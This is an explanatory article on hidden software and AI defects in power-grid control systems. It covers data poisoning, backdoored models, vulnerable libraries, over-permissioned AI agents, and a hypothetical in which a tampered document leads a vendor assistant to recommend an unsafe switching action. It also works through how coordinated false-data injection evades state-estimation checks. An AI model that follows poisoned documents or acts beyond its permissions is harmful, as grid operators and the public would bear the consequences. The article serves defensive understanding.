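# Hidden software and AI defects in the systems that run power grids

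## How software and AI are used to run a power grid

A power grid is the network of generators, transmission lines, substations and local distribution lines that supplies electricity to customers. Generation has to match consumption from second to second, which people could not manage by hand. Software monitors the grid, protects it and sends it operators' commands. A growing share of that software contains machine-learning models, which learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer.

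Any of this software can have a latent defect, which is a flaw in code, data, a model or a permission setting that has no visible effect until some condition occurs. Examples include poisoned training data, compromised models, vulnerable software libraries and AI agents with more permissions than their task needs. The harm a defect can do depends largely on where it sits between a sensor and a switch, so it helps to follow a single measurement along that path.

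### From a sensor to a command and back

At the substation where a transmission line ends, an instrument transformer scales the line's current from hundreds or thousands of amperes down to a few, which electronics can read safely. The scaled signal goes to a protection relay, a device that detects a fault on a line or machine and signals a circuit breaker to disconnect it. The relay compares current and voltage with settings that an engineer entered in advance. If a tree falls on the line and the current jumps, the relay typically trips the breaker within about a tenth of a second, without any action by control centre staff.

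A remote terminal unit (RTU), a small rugged computer in the substation, also collects the measurement, along with the positions of breakers and switches, and sends this data to the control centre's SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system that gathers grid measurements and sends remote commands. SCADA shows the values on operators' screens, raises an alarm when one crosses a limit, and stores them in an archive called a historian. SCADA is slow compared with a relay. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), gives an example in which SCADA takes one sample every four seconds, while phasor measurement units, newer sensors that stamp each reading with a precise time, deliver 30 samples a second.

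The readings arrive with small errors, at slightly different moments, and from only some points of the network. State estimation is the calculation that turns them into the grid's most likely voltages and flows. In the standard method, software searches for the set of voltages *x* that makes this sum as small as possible:

J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

Here zᵢ is a reading, hᵢ(x) is what that meter would show if the voltages were *x*, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error, so more accurate meters count for more. For example, one line might bring power into a substation and two lines carry it away, with meters reading 100, 61 and 42 megawatts. If losses are negligible, power in must equal power out, so the readings can't all be right. If the meters are equally accurate, the best fit is 101, 60 and 41. Had the third meter read 20, the best fit would have missed every reading by more than 6 megawatts.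 Engineers call the difference between a reading and its fitted value the residual, and a large one means that some reading is bad. Identifying which one takes more redundant measurements than these three meters provide.

The control centre uses the estimate to check whether any line is near its limit and whether losing one line would overload another. An operator who expects a problem may tell a generator to cut its output, or may open a breaker remotely. The breaker command goes out through SCADA to the RTU, and the breaker's new position comes back by the same route. A fault in that equipment can therefore mislead the operator about whether the command worked.

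Engineers call all of this operational technology (OT), which means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. They use the term to distinguish these systems from the information technology (IT) that handles a company's email and billing.

### Where the models sit

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) describes where AI is used in this equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the NSA, the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance covers critical infrastructure in general, not only electricity. It uses the Purdue model, which arranges systems in levels from sensors at the bottom to the office network at the top.

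| Purdue level | Equipment | AI uses that CISA and its partners list |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Mainly a source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers, RTUs | Small pre-trained models for spotting anomalies, balancing load or holding a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, operator screens | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to operators |
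| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, systems covering a region | Predictive maintenance; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Language models and AI agents for workflow; analysis of combined OT and IT data |

The current reading above starts at level 0 and passes through the RTU at level 1, where a protection relay also belongs. SCADA is at level 2. State estimation covers a whole region and fits best at level 3.

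According to the agencies, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3. Large language models, which produce text in reply to a written prompt, typically work at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data that the company has exported from OT. This division is common practice, but the technology doesn't enforce it. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, has been piloting an assistant that places a language model much closer to live operations than the corporate network is. As Stewart and colleagues describe it, the assistant combines a generative model with other machine learning and fixed rules, reads free-form outage reports, and matches them against SCADA data, maps and weather.

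### Which models advise and which act

Forecasting is the oldest of the main uses. Utilities have long predicted demand with statistics, and neural networks now do this with more inputs, such as past load, weather, and expected wind and solar output. The next day's generator schedule is based on these forecasts, so a bad one can leave the grid short of reserves, even though forecasts are formally advisory and don't directly control equipment.

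Predictive maintenance models use sensor data such as temperature and vibration to estimate which transformer or inverter will fail next. Argonne National Laboratory's *Revolutionizing energy grid maintenance* describes such software, which researchers developed with power companies. These models also only give advice, and a crew still decides whether to open the equipment. Their weakness is a lack of failure data, because transformers seldom fail. Stewart and colleagues warn that a utility with only a dozen recorded failures may not be able to train a purely data-driven model. Simulated failures can supply the missing data, but simulations tend to leave out unusual cases that occur on a real network.

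Fault location is closer to direct control of the grid. After a short circuit, a model estimates where the line is damaged. If a repair crew relies on a wrong estimate, they dig in the wrong place and the outage lasts longer. If switching software uses the same estimate, it could isolate the wrong section of line.

Voltage control is the task with the strongest case for letting models act without human approval. Utilities try to keep voltage within about 5% of its nominal value. On a local network, that means coordinating many voltage regulators with the inverters of distributed energy resources (DER), the small generators, batteries and flexible loads connected there. An operator could hardly approve every adjustment. Researchers have trained models for grid control by trial and error in simulators, but Stewart and colleagues report that the industry is still cautious about fully autonomous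 control. They put real-time autonomous control in the highest band of their consequence ranking. One reason is that generic models can misread grid data. On a 60-hertz system, a drop of 0.2 hertz is a major event, but a model not adapted to grid data may treat it as noise.

Operator assistants answer questions in ordinary language. Two examples, both advisory, are the CAISO pilot and Project Orca, a chatbot at the utility Southern California Edison that draws on the company's telecom manuals and data. Orca's users are the engineers who maintain the communications network, not the people who dispatch power.

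The AI that utilities had in service in 2026 was mostly advisory. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reported that in October AI was helping utilities forecast demand and rank maintenance work. The South Carolina utility Santee Cooper is moving towards AI-driven forecasting with Google, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, listed facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service as uses of AI by utilities in New York.

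PJM, a regional transmission organisation (RTO) that runs the high-voltage grid across much of the eastern United States, uses a Google-built tool called HyperQ to review applications to connect new power plants, checking for example whether an applicant controls the proposed site. Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, described better forecasting, outage planning and transformer monitoring as things AI tools *can* do for PJM, and added that PJM was not talking about autonomous operation of the grid. Khan, PJM's chief strategy officer, has good reason to promote AI, which makes this restraint more believable. Duke Energy also uses AI to speed up parts of the connection process, according to Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster*. Connection work is part of planning and is several steps removed from operating a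 circuit breaker. But *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI to manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

The best-documented case of AI that takes action on a grid is somewhat older. Entergy Louisiana uses smart-meter data to predict which local transformers are close to failing, and Stewart and colleagues describe a system that also reroutes power and isolates problems automatically. They cite trade-press reports of 536 prevented outages and more than 48,000 avoided outage minutes. Utilities have rerouted power automatically for years without machine learning, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain is due to the model.

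Nobody has a full count of such systems. On 17 September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry into AI at the state's electric, gas and water utilities. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) describes the inquiry as an audit. Utilities must now report twice a year on how they use AI and whether each system is classical machine learning or a generative model, with first filings due in 60 days, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). Even this inventory may be hard to produce. An expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

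### How a model gets into a utility, and who can look inside it

Stewart and colleagues describe four ways a utility can acquire an AI model: build it, buy it, buy a tool that contains models, or install a field device that runs one. They don't specify who can inspect the model in each case, but that follows fairly directly from who holds the training data and the model's files.

A utility that builds its own model has the data, code and learned parameters, so its engineers can examine all of them. The main exception is generative models, which take so much data and computing to train from scratch that builders usually adapt a model another company has already trained. They can then inspect their own additions but not the data used to train the original model.

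A utility that buys a model can inspect less of it than one that builds its own. If the supplier hands over the model's files, the utility's staff can scan them and test the model as much as they like, but they usually can't see the training data. If the model stays on the supplier's cloud service, staff can only send it inputs and study the outputs, and the supplier may replace it with a new version at any time.

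When a utility buys a tool, such as an outage-management system with a prediction feature, inspection is mostly up to the vendor. Even the vendor may not know everything about the tool, because its maker, the integrator who installs it and the developer of the underlying model can be three separate companies. The utility may not know that the tool contains a model. CISA and its partners therefore want buyers to require a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a product's components, and an account of where its AI models come from.

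A model in a field device is the hardest to reach because it comes built into the equipment and the manufacturer normally controls its updates. It is often shrunk to fit a small processor. The meter maker Itron is adding Nvidia processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices at the edge of the grid, so that meters can run AI models. A flaw in a model shared across so many devices could lead to a common-cause failure, in which several components fail at once because they share a defect or dependency.

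The size of the utility matters as much as the route. Large utilities have test laboratories and research partners. Small ones tend to buy finished products and often lack the bargaining power to make a supplier change anything, so the utilities least able to inspect a model are also the most likely to take one on trust. Access can also differ between utilities that use the same software. Dairyland Power Cooperative, in the US Midwest, built a private generative AI platform called VoltWrite and now offers it as a service to other rural cooperatives. Dairyland can inspect the platform directly, but its customers have to ask Dairyland about it.

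### The four kinds of defect

Data poisoning is the corruption of the data a model learns from, so that the model behaves wrongly. A compromised model is one whose parameters or files someone has altered, deliberately or by mistake, so that it no longer behaves as the utility expects. The best-known form is a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern. A vulnerable library is reusable code with a security flaw, which every program that includes the code may inherit. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose actions and carries them out through tools and accounts. An agent is over-permissioned if its tools or accounts allow more actions than its task requires.

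Data poisoning is easy to confuse with false data injection, in which an attacker alters live measurements so that the systems reading them misjudge the state of the grid. Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) reports that several studies from Saman Zonouz's laboratory at the university have shown that false or manipulated data can mislead AI systems. A sound model works again once an injection attack stops and correct measurements return, but a poisoned model stays compromised until somebody retrains or replaces it.

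Each of the four can be accidental or deliberate. CISA and its partners refer to "intentional or inadvertent data poisoning". Stewart and colleagues give the example of a zero in a SCADA record, which may mean that a sensor was offline rather than that the value was zero. A model trained on thousands of such records learns something false, even though nobody tampered with the data. A supplier can ship a model that was badly retrained or one that was sabotaged. Flaws in libraries are mostly ordinary coding mistakes, though an attacker sometimes slips malicious code into a project that others rely on. Excess permissions usually begin when someone in a hurry gives an agent a broad account because a narrow one takes longer to set up, but an intruder or a dishonest employee can also widen an account's permissions.

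The difference between accidental and planted flaws matters most for testing. An accidental flaw appears whenever the condition that triggers it occurs, which may well be during a test. Someone who plants a flaw can choose the trigger, and will choose one that the utility's tests are unlikely to include.

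## How these defects differ from physical grid faults

A physical fault is a failure of equipment or insulation, such as a short circuit or a broken conductor. Engineers designed the grid's defences for these faults, assuming that a fault is local, that it disturbs current or voltage enough for instruments to detect, that a relay will disconnect the damaged part in a fraction of a second, and that the rest of the grid can manage without that part. Poisoned data, compromised models, vulnerable libraries and over-permissioned agents usually violate most of these assumptions.

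### The fault that grid engineers plan for

The European Union's regulation on operating transmission systems defines a fault in purely physical terms, as a short circuit, a broken conductor, an interrupted circuit or an intermittent connection that leaves part of the network permanently unavailable. Such a fault is local because the disturbance it causes weakens with distance. A short circuit draws a very large current and pulls the voltage down, and relays near the damage detect these changes most clearly. They can therefore disconnect one line with little information about the rest of the grid.

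Losing that line is acceptable because of the N-1 rule, which requires a grid with N elements to stay within its limits after losing any one of them. Suppose two lines supply a town, and each can carry 100 megawatts. If the town uses 90 megawatts, either line can fail and the other can carry the full load. If it uses 120, the grid breaks the rule because one line alone would overload, even though the two together have 80 megawatts to spare.

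In North America the rule appears in *TPL-001-5.1*, a planning standard of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Planners simulate the loss of a single generator, circuit or transformer. They must show that the grid stays stable, that no equipment exceeds its rating and that, generally, only customers whom the lost element served directly lose power. The standard also covers some multiple failures, such as a short circuit followed by a breaker that sticks, or the loss of two circuits on one tower.

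Planners also have to study the consequences of a list of extreme events, but they don't have to show that the grid would stay within normal limits. The list includes a successful cyber attack, along with wildfires and hurricanes, as a possible cause of losing two generating stations. Planners can add events from their own experience, but the list has no entry for thousands of small devices operating incorrectly at the same time. Utility Dive reported that in 2023 NERC and its regional partners acknowledged that planners largely left coordinated attacks out of their models because the threat was relatively new.

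### How the four defects compare

| | Is it local? | Does it have an electrical signature? | Can a relay clear it? | Does N-1 planning cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical fault | Usually | Yes, a jump in current or a dip in voltage | Yes, typically within a tenth of a second | Yes, for the loss of one element |
| Poisoned data | No. Every model trained on the data can inherit the error | None of its own. The result resembles an ordinary bad forecast or setting | No. Engineers have to correct the data and retrain the model | Only if the bad output costs the grid a single element |
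| Compromised model | Only if a single device runs it | None until the triggering condition occurs, and perhaps little then | No. A relay can disconnect equipment the model controls, but the model stays in service | One failed device, yes. Every copy failing together, no |
| Vulnerable library | No. Products from several makers may contain the same code | None while the flaw is dormant | No. The relay's own software may contain the library | Not if several products fail together |
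| Over-permissioned agent | The agent may run on one server, but its reach is as wide as its accounts | Only that of normal switching, because its commands are valid | No. Opening a healthy line's breaker isn't a fault | One wrong command, yes. A rapid series of them, no |

The relay column is the most uniform because a relay has no information about why current or voltage changed. It can respond to a software defect only after the defect has caused an electrical problem. If a poisoned forecasting model underestimates tomorrow evening's demand, currents and voltages will stay normal until the evening, when the grid runs short of generation. A failure in monitoring software may leave operators unaware of trouble elsewhere without disturbing the grid itself, as happened before the 2003 North American blackout.

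Unlike the other three defects, an over-permissioned agent can affect many sites without being copied, because its account has more authority than its task requires. If the account covers twenty substations when the task concerns one, a single mistake can affect all twenty. The equipment at each substation will be working correctly when it carries out the command, since the command comes from an authorised account.

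How far a defect in a model or library spreads depends on how many copies there are and who has them. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure from Australia's national science agency, that a compromise in the AI supply chain can expose organisations that are otherwise independent. For example, no short circuit could affect two utilities on different continents with no power line between them, but both could buy the same defective forecasting model, and a map of physical connections wouldn't show that link.

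Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a transmission operator uses an assistant supplied by a vendor. Somebody tampers with one of the documents the assistant draws on, and it recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks consistent with procedure. A tired operator accepts the recommendation. No component has failed at that point, and each step looks normal on its own. The review draws on published literature rather than grid incidents, so it supports the claim that this could happen but provides little evidence of how likely it is.

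### Why extra copies stop helping

Engineers usually protect against failure by installing spare devices. Whether this works depends on how often the devices fail for the same reason. A simple formula for the chance that all of them fail together is:

P = βp + ((1−β)p)ⁿ

Here p is the chance that any one device fails when the grid needs it, n is the number of devices, and β (beta) is the share of each device's failures that come from a cause common to all n devices. The term βp is the chance of a shared failure, which disables every device at once. The other term is the chance that all the devices happen to fail separately.

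Take three redundant devices, each with a 1% chance of failure, so p = 0.01. If they have no shared causes, β is 0 and P is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of failures have a shared cause:

P = 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)³ = 0.001 + 0.0000007

The result is about one in a thousand, and nearly all of it comes from the shared term. If failures were independent, a fourth device would lower the probability to one in a hundred million. With β at 0.1, a fourth device would change almost nothing, because the shared term doesn't depend on n.

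Physical devices of the same type tend to fail at different times because they differ slightly. One may have a weaker solder joint, for example, while another sits in a hotter cabinet. Copies of a program don't vary in this way. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) explains that if three devices run identical software and receive the same input, a condition that activates a latent defect in one activates it in all three.

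Suppose the devices have no other weakness, and the condition occurs on one in every hundred occasions when the grid needs them. Each device still has p = 0.01, but every failure is now shared, so β = 1 and P = 0.01, ten thousand times higher than for independent devices. This value of P is an average over all those occasions. When the condition occurs, all three devices are certain to fail. On the other ninety-nine occasions they all work, and their agreement looks like evidence that they are reliable.

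Real systems fall between these extremes. Shorthill and colleagues adapted a checklist for estimating β, raising its upper limit from 0.3 for hardware to 0.999 for software. They applied it to a nuclear reactor's automatic shutdown system, which has eight identical processors in four groups. For a failure of all eight, they estimated β at 0.045 for hardware and 0.429 for software. Having separate sensors for each group lowers the software figure, because a reading that triggers the defect in one group may never reach the others. Most of the remaining software failure probability comes from failures shared within a single group, and only about 0.3% of the total comes from independent failures.

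Separate inputs are therefore a partial defence even when the code is identical. They probably help less on a power grid, where a large disturbance can reach hundreds of devices within moments. The β values also deserve some caution, because they come from engineers' scores on the checklist and not from counts of failures.

*Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, which Idaho National Laboratory prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2026, summarises an industry study of digital equipment failures at nuclear plants between 1987 and 2006. Of 49 events in safety systems, 27 involved a defect common to redundant channels, but a common-cause failure did not disable a whole safety system in any of the 49. Of 273 events in other systems, 77 involved common defects.

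Shared defects turned up often but rarely caused the worst outcome in the systems that mattered most. A shared defect does harm only if the condition that triggers it reaches every channel before somebody finds and repairs the flaw. Nuclear safety systems are also simple, well separated and seldom called on to act. The plants' ordinary control systems shared power supplies and communication links, and the study found them more vulnerable to common-cause failure. Much grid software is more like these control systems than like a reactor's safety system.

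A utility can replace a cracked insulator with a sound one, but a replacement device with the same software has the same defect. Software also doesn't wear out, so years of good service don't show that it is free of defects. The NRC describes a nuclear case in which staff discovered only years after installation that the relays controlling emergency diesel generators contained software. This meant the generators had a possible common-cause failure that nobody had considered.

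### Hidden failures in protection relays

Grid engineers studied latent defects long before utilities used machine learning. In the 1990s Arun Phadke of Virginia Tech, James Thorp of Cornell and their colleagues studied what they called hidden failures, mainly in protection relays. Phadke's *Hidden failures in electric power systems* defines them as failures that cause no discernible change in the network and so go undetected. A nearby short circuit, overload or reversal of power flow then exposes the defect, and the relay disconnects healthy equipment when the grid most needs it.

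Barnes, Mate and Tabarez (2021), in *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid*, explain how this can happen in a common protection scheme. A line has a relay at each end. When one relay detects a fault outside the line, it sends a blocking signal that stops the other from tripping. Engineers chose this arrangement so that the relays could still clear a fault on the line itself if the communication link was broken. But the link carries a signal only during outside faults, and the rest of the time a broken link looks the same as a working one. When a fault next occurs on a neighbouring line, the blocking signal doesn't arrive, a relay trips the healthy line, and the grid loses two lines instead of one. A related scheme avoids the problem by sending a signal continuously, so that a break in the link shows up immediately.

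Hidden failures have had serious consequences. *Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages*, a 1996 article by Phadke and Thorp, cites a study which found that relays played some part in 75% of major disturbances in North America between 1984 and 1988. That figure covers any relay involvement, so the share due to hidden failures must be smaller. Barnes and colleagues cite estimates that about 10% of protective device operations are misoperations and that relay misoperations cause 70% of events in which the grid loses two elements. They list the 1977 New York blackout among outages attributed to hidden failures. In southern Idaho in 1995, a relay wrongly tripped a line because of a fault on a parallel one. A third parallel line then overloaded and tripped, and several gigawatts of demand had to be disconnected.

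Digital relays have removed some of the old mechanical causes of hidden failure, such as sticking timers, and can test parts of themselves, but they can't detect whether an engineer entered the right settings. Gao, Thorp and Hou (2012), in *Case Studies*, count firmware (the software built into a device) and settings among the sources of hidden failure, and trace most cases to maintenance. For example, a technician may change a relay's settings for a test and forget to restore them. Bach and Henneaux (2024) note that most models of unwanted tripping date from the era of electromechanical relays, so estimates of how often these failures occur in modern equipment are weak.

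The research on relays also shows drawbacks to the obvious remedy for a high β, which is to buy devices from different makers. Many utilities used to do this, but Barnes and colleagues report that the trend is now towards identical relays. Different brands often contain parts from the same suppliers, and engineers who configure two kinds of relay make more mistakes. Diversity can therefore lower β but raise p. If β falls from 0.1 to 0.05 while p rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the utility gains nothing because the shared term stays at 0.001.

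Hidden failures in relays differ from the defects in the table mainly in where they can be triggered. A 1994 Virginia Tech dissertation, *Analysis of power system disturbances due to relay hidden failures*, introduced the "region of vulnerability", the area within which an abnormal event can expose a given defect. For a relay, this usually means adjacent lines and substations. That limit makes the problem manageable, since engineers can work out which relays would do the most damage and watch those more closely. A defect in widely used software can appear wherever the software runs and the triggering condition occurs, which on 16 August 2016 was a large part of southern California.

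### The Blue Cut fire

The Blue Cut fire began at 10:36 that morning in the Cajon Pass and moved towards a corridor of high-voltage lines. According to NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017), the fire had caused 15 line faults by the end of the day. The most important came at 11:45, when two phases of a 500-kilovolt line short-circuited. The protection worked properly and cleared the fault in about 42 milliseconds. No solar plant lost its connection as a direct result, but solar output across a wide area fell by a total of 1,178 megawatts.

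About 700 megawatts of this loss came from a measurement error. An inverter turns a solar panel's direct current into alternating current. To do this, its control software must follow the grid's voltage wave, which it also uses to calculate frequency. The short circuit suddenly shifted and distorted the wave, and because the software calculated frequency almost instantaneously, it produced a value below 57 hertz. The true frequency of the western grid never fell below 59.867 hertz. The inverters were set to disconnect within 10 milliseconds at 57 hertz or less, so they shut down and stayed off for about five minutes.

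Roughly 450 megawatts more was lost when inverters paused because the voltage had dropped below 90% of its nominal value. This was a normal setting at the time, and their output returned over about two minutes. About 100 megawatts more was lost when inverters tripped because of excess current on their direct-current side, which the manufacturers had not yet explained when NERC published its findings. These figures are rounded and add up to slightly more than the total, which may itself be too low because it comes from SCADA readings about four seconds apart.

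The 57-hertz setting came from a misunderstanding of a NERC standard, which listed "instantaneous trip" for frequencies that low. Many manufacturers thought the standard required their inverters to disconnect, but NERC's investigators read it as allowing the inverters to disconnect if the equipment needed protection. Buying from several manufacturers would have been a poor defence, because many of them had misread the same standard.

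As engineers would expect, the fault on the line was local, obvious, and over in a fraction of a second. The inverters' response was unusual. They had operated normally until a particular distortion of the voltage exposed the flaw in many of them at once. Once the utility and CAISO knew what to look for, they found eleven losses of this type between August 2016 and May 2017, including four on the day of the fire.

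The grid absorbed the loss, and frequency recovered in about seven minutes. Operators hold reserves to cover their largest single loss, but NERC warned that a widespread shutdown after one fault could exceed those reserves. Its task force simulated a future grid with more solar power and found that a single transmission fault could lower the voltage enough to affect about 7,200 megawatts of inverters.

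The manufacturer agreed to a simple correction, making its inverters wait five seconds before they disconnected for low frequency. Stopping inverters from pausing at low voltage was harder. One manufacturer said that 40% of its installed inverters would need major changes or replacement, and some other makers had gone out of business.

Blue Cut involved no attacker or AI, and its flaw was not one of the four in the table. It is useful because investigators thoroughly documented a latent defect in mass-produced control software, even replaying recordings of the fault into the inverters. Similar losses have continued. *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection*, by NERC and WECC, the reliability organisation for the western grid, covers four events in 2024 in which normally cleared faults led to losses of up to 1,046 megawatts of solar and wind power. The causes may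 differ from those in 2016, but plants still shut down unexpectedly after the protection has cleared the fault, which NERC's *2023 Southwest UT Disturbance Report* calls a significant risk to reliability.

### Where the contrast fails

Physical faults can share a cause too. The Blue Cut fire produced 15 of them in one day. An ice storm can bring down dozens of lines, and transformers from one faulty batch may wear out at the same time. European law has a term, "exceptional contingency", for several simultaneous losses with a common cause. The hardware β of 0.045 in the reactor example is small but well above zero.

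Planners have also been slow to deal with some shared physical causes. *NERC Reliability Standard TPL-008-1* (Kang, 2025) describes a standard that fills a gap in the existing planning rules for extreme heat and cold. The standard followed a federal order from 2023, although people have known for as long as grids have existed that cold weather affects many power plants at once. The N-1 rule was always a simplification, because storms, like software defects, can disable several components at once.

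Hidden software and AI defects differ from physical faults in how much warning planners get. Planners can see a storm in a forecast and identify the power lines in its path, and they can look up the age of their transformers. But to find every device that contains a particular library or model, they need records that many utilities don't have.

Some of these defects are also planted deliberately. *Categories of Security Vulnerabilities in ICS* (2022), from the US Department of Energy's Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force, uses the term "maker breaker blindness" for the habit among engineers of industrial control systems of planning for random events, such as bad weather and noisy sensors, and overlooking people who want to cause a failure. Probabilities like p describe how often something happens by chance, so they are little help in assessing a backdoor whose author decides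 when it will activate. Planning studies also often give operators time to adjust the grid between losses, which an attacker has no reason to allow.

A software defect can harm the grid only through physical equipment, so the older defences still limit the damage. For example, a bad forecast can lead operators to overload a transformer, but a relay with sound software and correct settings will then disconnect it as it would after any other overload. If the defect affects only one device, the N-1 rule protects the grid as well as it does against a lightning strike. These defences are weakest when the defect is in the relays or affects many devices at once.

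Because the harm is physical, staff may look for a physical cause. Shane Fry, whose company sells security software for grid devices, argues in T&D World's *The Hidden Crisis in Power Delivery* (2026) that operators may treat a software failure as an equipment outage and send a repair crew. The crew might replace the device with an identical one, and power would return until the same condition occurred again.

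## Poisoned and corrupted data

Wrong data can harm a grid even when every program and device works as designed. False live measurements distort software's results only while they continue, but poisoned training data leaves a lasting flaw in a model. Grid engineers have had methods for detecting false live measurements since the 1970s, and the best-known attack on those methods shows how such measurements can escape detection.

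### How false measurements can pass the bad-data test

In its simplified linear form, state estimation assumes that

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x is the list of unknown voltages (strictly, their phase angles), and e is the list of meter errors. The matrix H is the grid model. It gives the effect of each voltage on each reading, which depends on how the lines connect and on their impedance. If the meters are equally accurate, the best fit is

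x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz

and the residual is r = z − Hx̂. From the residuals the software calculates J, the weighted sum of squares that state estimation makes as small as possible. If J is larger than ordinary meter errors would plausibly produce, the software reports bad data.

Suppose three meters measure one unknown quantity x. Two should read x and the third should read 2x, so H = (1, 1, 2). They read 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and the best fit is (1.0 + 1.1 + 2 × 2.0) / 6, or about 1.017. If the meters' typical error is 0.05, J is 3.3. With three readings and one unknown, ordinary errors push J above 6.0 only 5% of the time, so 6.0 is a reasonable alarm threshold. If a fault then raises the second meter's reading by 0.2, to 1.3, J rises to 30 and triggers the alarm.

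Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker who changes several readings together can avoid this. The attacker picks any error c and adds Hc to the readings, which is exactly how the readings would change if the true voltages had moved by c. The new estimate is

(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ(z + Hc) = x̂ + (HᵀH)⁻¹HᵀHc = x̂ + c

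and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r

The estimate is now wrong by c, and the residual hasn't changed at all. A stricter threshold wouldn't help, because the false readings score exactly as well as the true ones did. The same algebra works when some meters count for more than others. With c = 0.2, the attacker adds 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4:

| Case | Readings | Estimate | Residuals | J |
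|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original readings | 1.0, 1.1, 2.0 | 1.017 | −0.017, 0.083, −0.033 | 3.3 |
| Second meter 0.2 too high | 1.0, 1.3, 2.0 | 1.050 | −0.050, 0.250, −0.100 | 30 |
| Coordinated change, c = 0.2 | 1.2, 1.3, 2.4 | 1.217 | −0.017, 0.083, −0.033 | 3.3 |

The coordinated change shifts the estimate six times as far as the faulty meter does, without triggering an alarm. The test only checks whether the readings agree with each other and with the grid model. At a substation where meters show 100 megawatts flowing in and 61 and 42 flowing out, adding 10 to both the inflow reading and one outflow reading leaves the 3-megawatt mismatch unchanged.

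Accidental errors can also go undetected. If the third meter in the example reads 0.2 too high, J happens to stay at 3.3 because the new error roughly offsets an existing one. *Anomaly Detection with Machine Learning Algorithms in Large-Scale Power Grids* (2026) points out that faulty sensors and communication links corrupt measurements, as attackers do. Engineers knew by 1989 that the residual test can miss some mistakes in the grid model itself, such as a line recorded as connected when it isn't. Liu and colleagues' contribution was to show that somebody could produce undetectable errors on purpose.

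### What the attacker needs

The attack requires knowledge and access that few outsiders have. In a longer version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) explain that the attacker must know H, which changes whenever a line fails or goes out for maintenance. Power companies normally keep this information in well-guarded control centres. The attacker must also alter the chosen readings consistently, either at the meters or as the readings travel to the control centre. Many meters are inside protected substations.

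However, an attacker may need to alter only a few meters. Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on five standard test grids, the largest of which has 300 buses (points where lines, generators and loads connect) and 1,122 meters. In every grid, four altered readings were enough to cause some undetected error. On the largest grid, putting a chosen error into one chosen voltage usually took about ten altered readings. Each voltage affects only nearby meters, so the attacker only has to make those meters' readings consistent with one another.

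Those figures apply to an attacker who can choose the most useful meters. For an attacker who controlled a random 30% of all meters, the chance that any undetectable change existed was about 0.6 on the 300-bus grid and 0.1 on a 118-bus grid. An intruder with access to a few substations would probably fall somewhere between the attacker who chooses meters and the one who gets them at random. Even when every possible change would create some inconsistency, an attacker can keep it below the alarm threshold, but this limits the size of the error.

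The linear model also makes the attack look more effective than it may be on a real power grid, whose equations are nonlinear. Liu and colleagues accept that an attack based on the linear model may have limited effect on a large system, but other researchers soon extended the idea to the full equations. The assumption that H is secret has weakened too. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection* (2026) cites work on "blind" attacks, which estimate the grid's structure from the measurements, and a 2025 paper on attacks that need minimal network information.

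According to *Metrics for Assessment of Smart Grid Data Integrity Attacks*, false data has consequences only when the operator responds to the wrong estimate by changing what the generators produce. Liu and colleagues add that an experienced operator may notice that something is wrong. This safeguard is lost if software adjusts equipment directly from the estimate.

### Defences against false measurements

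One defense is to protect some of the meters so well that nobody can alter them. In the three-meter example, protecting any one meter is enough. If the attacker can't change the first reading, the 0.2 that the attack would add to it has to be zero, which forces c to be zero and removes the whole attack. Liu and colleagues prove that an undetectable attack always exists if there are fewer protected meters than unknown voltages. On the 300-bus grid, a utility would therefore have to secure about 300 carefully chosen meters out of 1,122 to rule out every such attack. Protecting fewer meters would still make attacks harder, particularly where readings are sparse.

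Phasor measurement units help because they measure voltage angles directly and add redundancy. Some ordinary readings are critical, meaning that the software can't calculate part of the grid's state without them. No other reading can contradict a critical one, so its residual is always zero and the test never catches an error in it. In 2006, researchers proposed placing phasor units where they would make such readings redundant. But phasor data also travels over communication networks, and attackers can falsify it. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) cites a 2017 paper on false data attacks against phasor measurements that evade a detection method designed for them.

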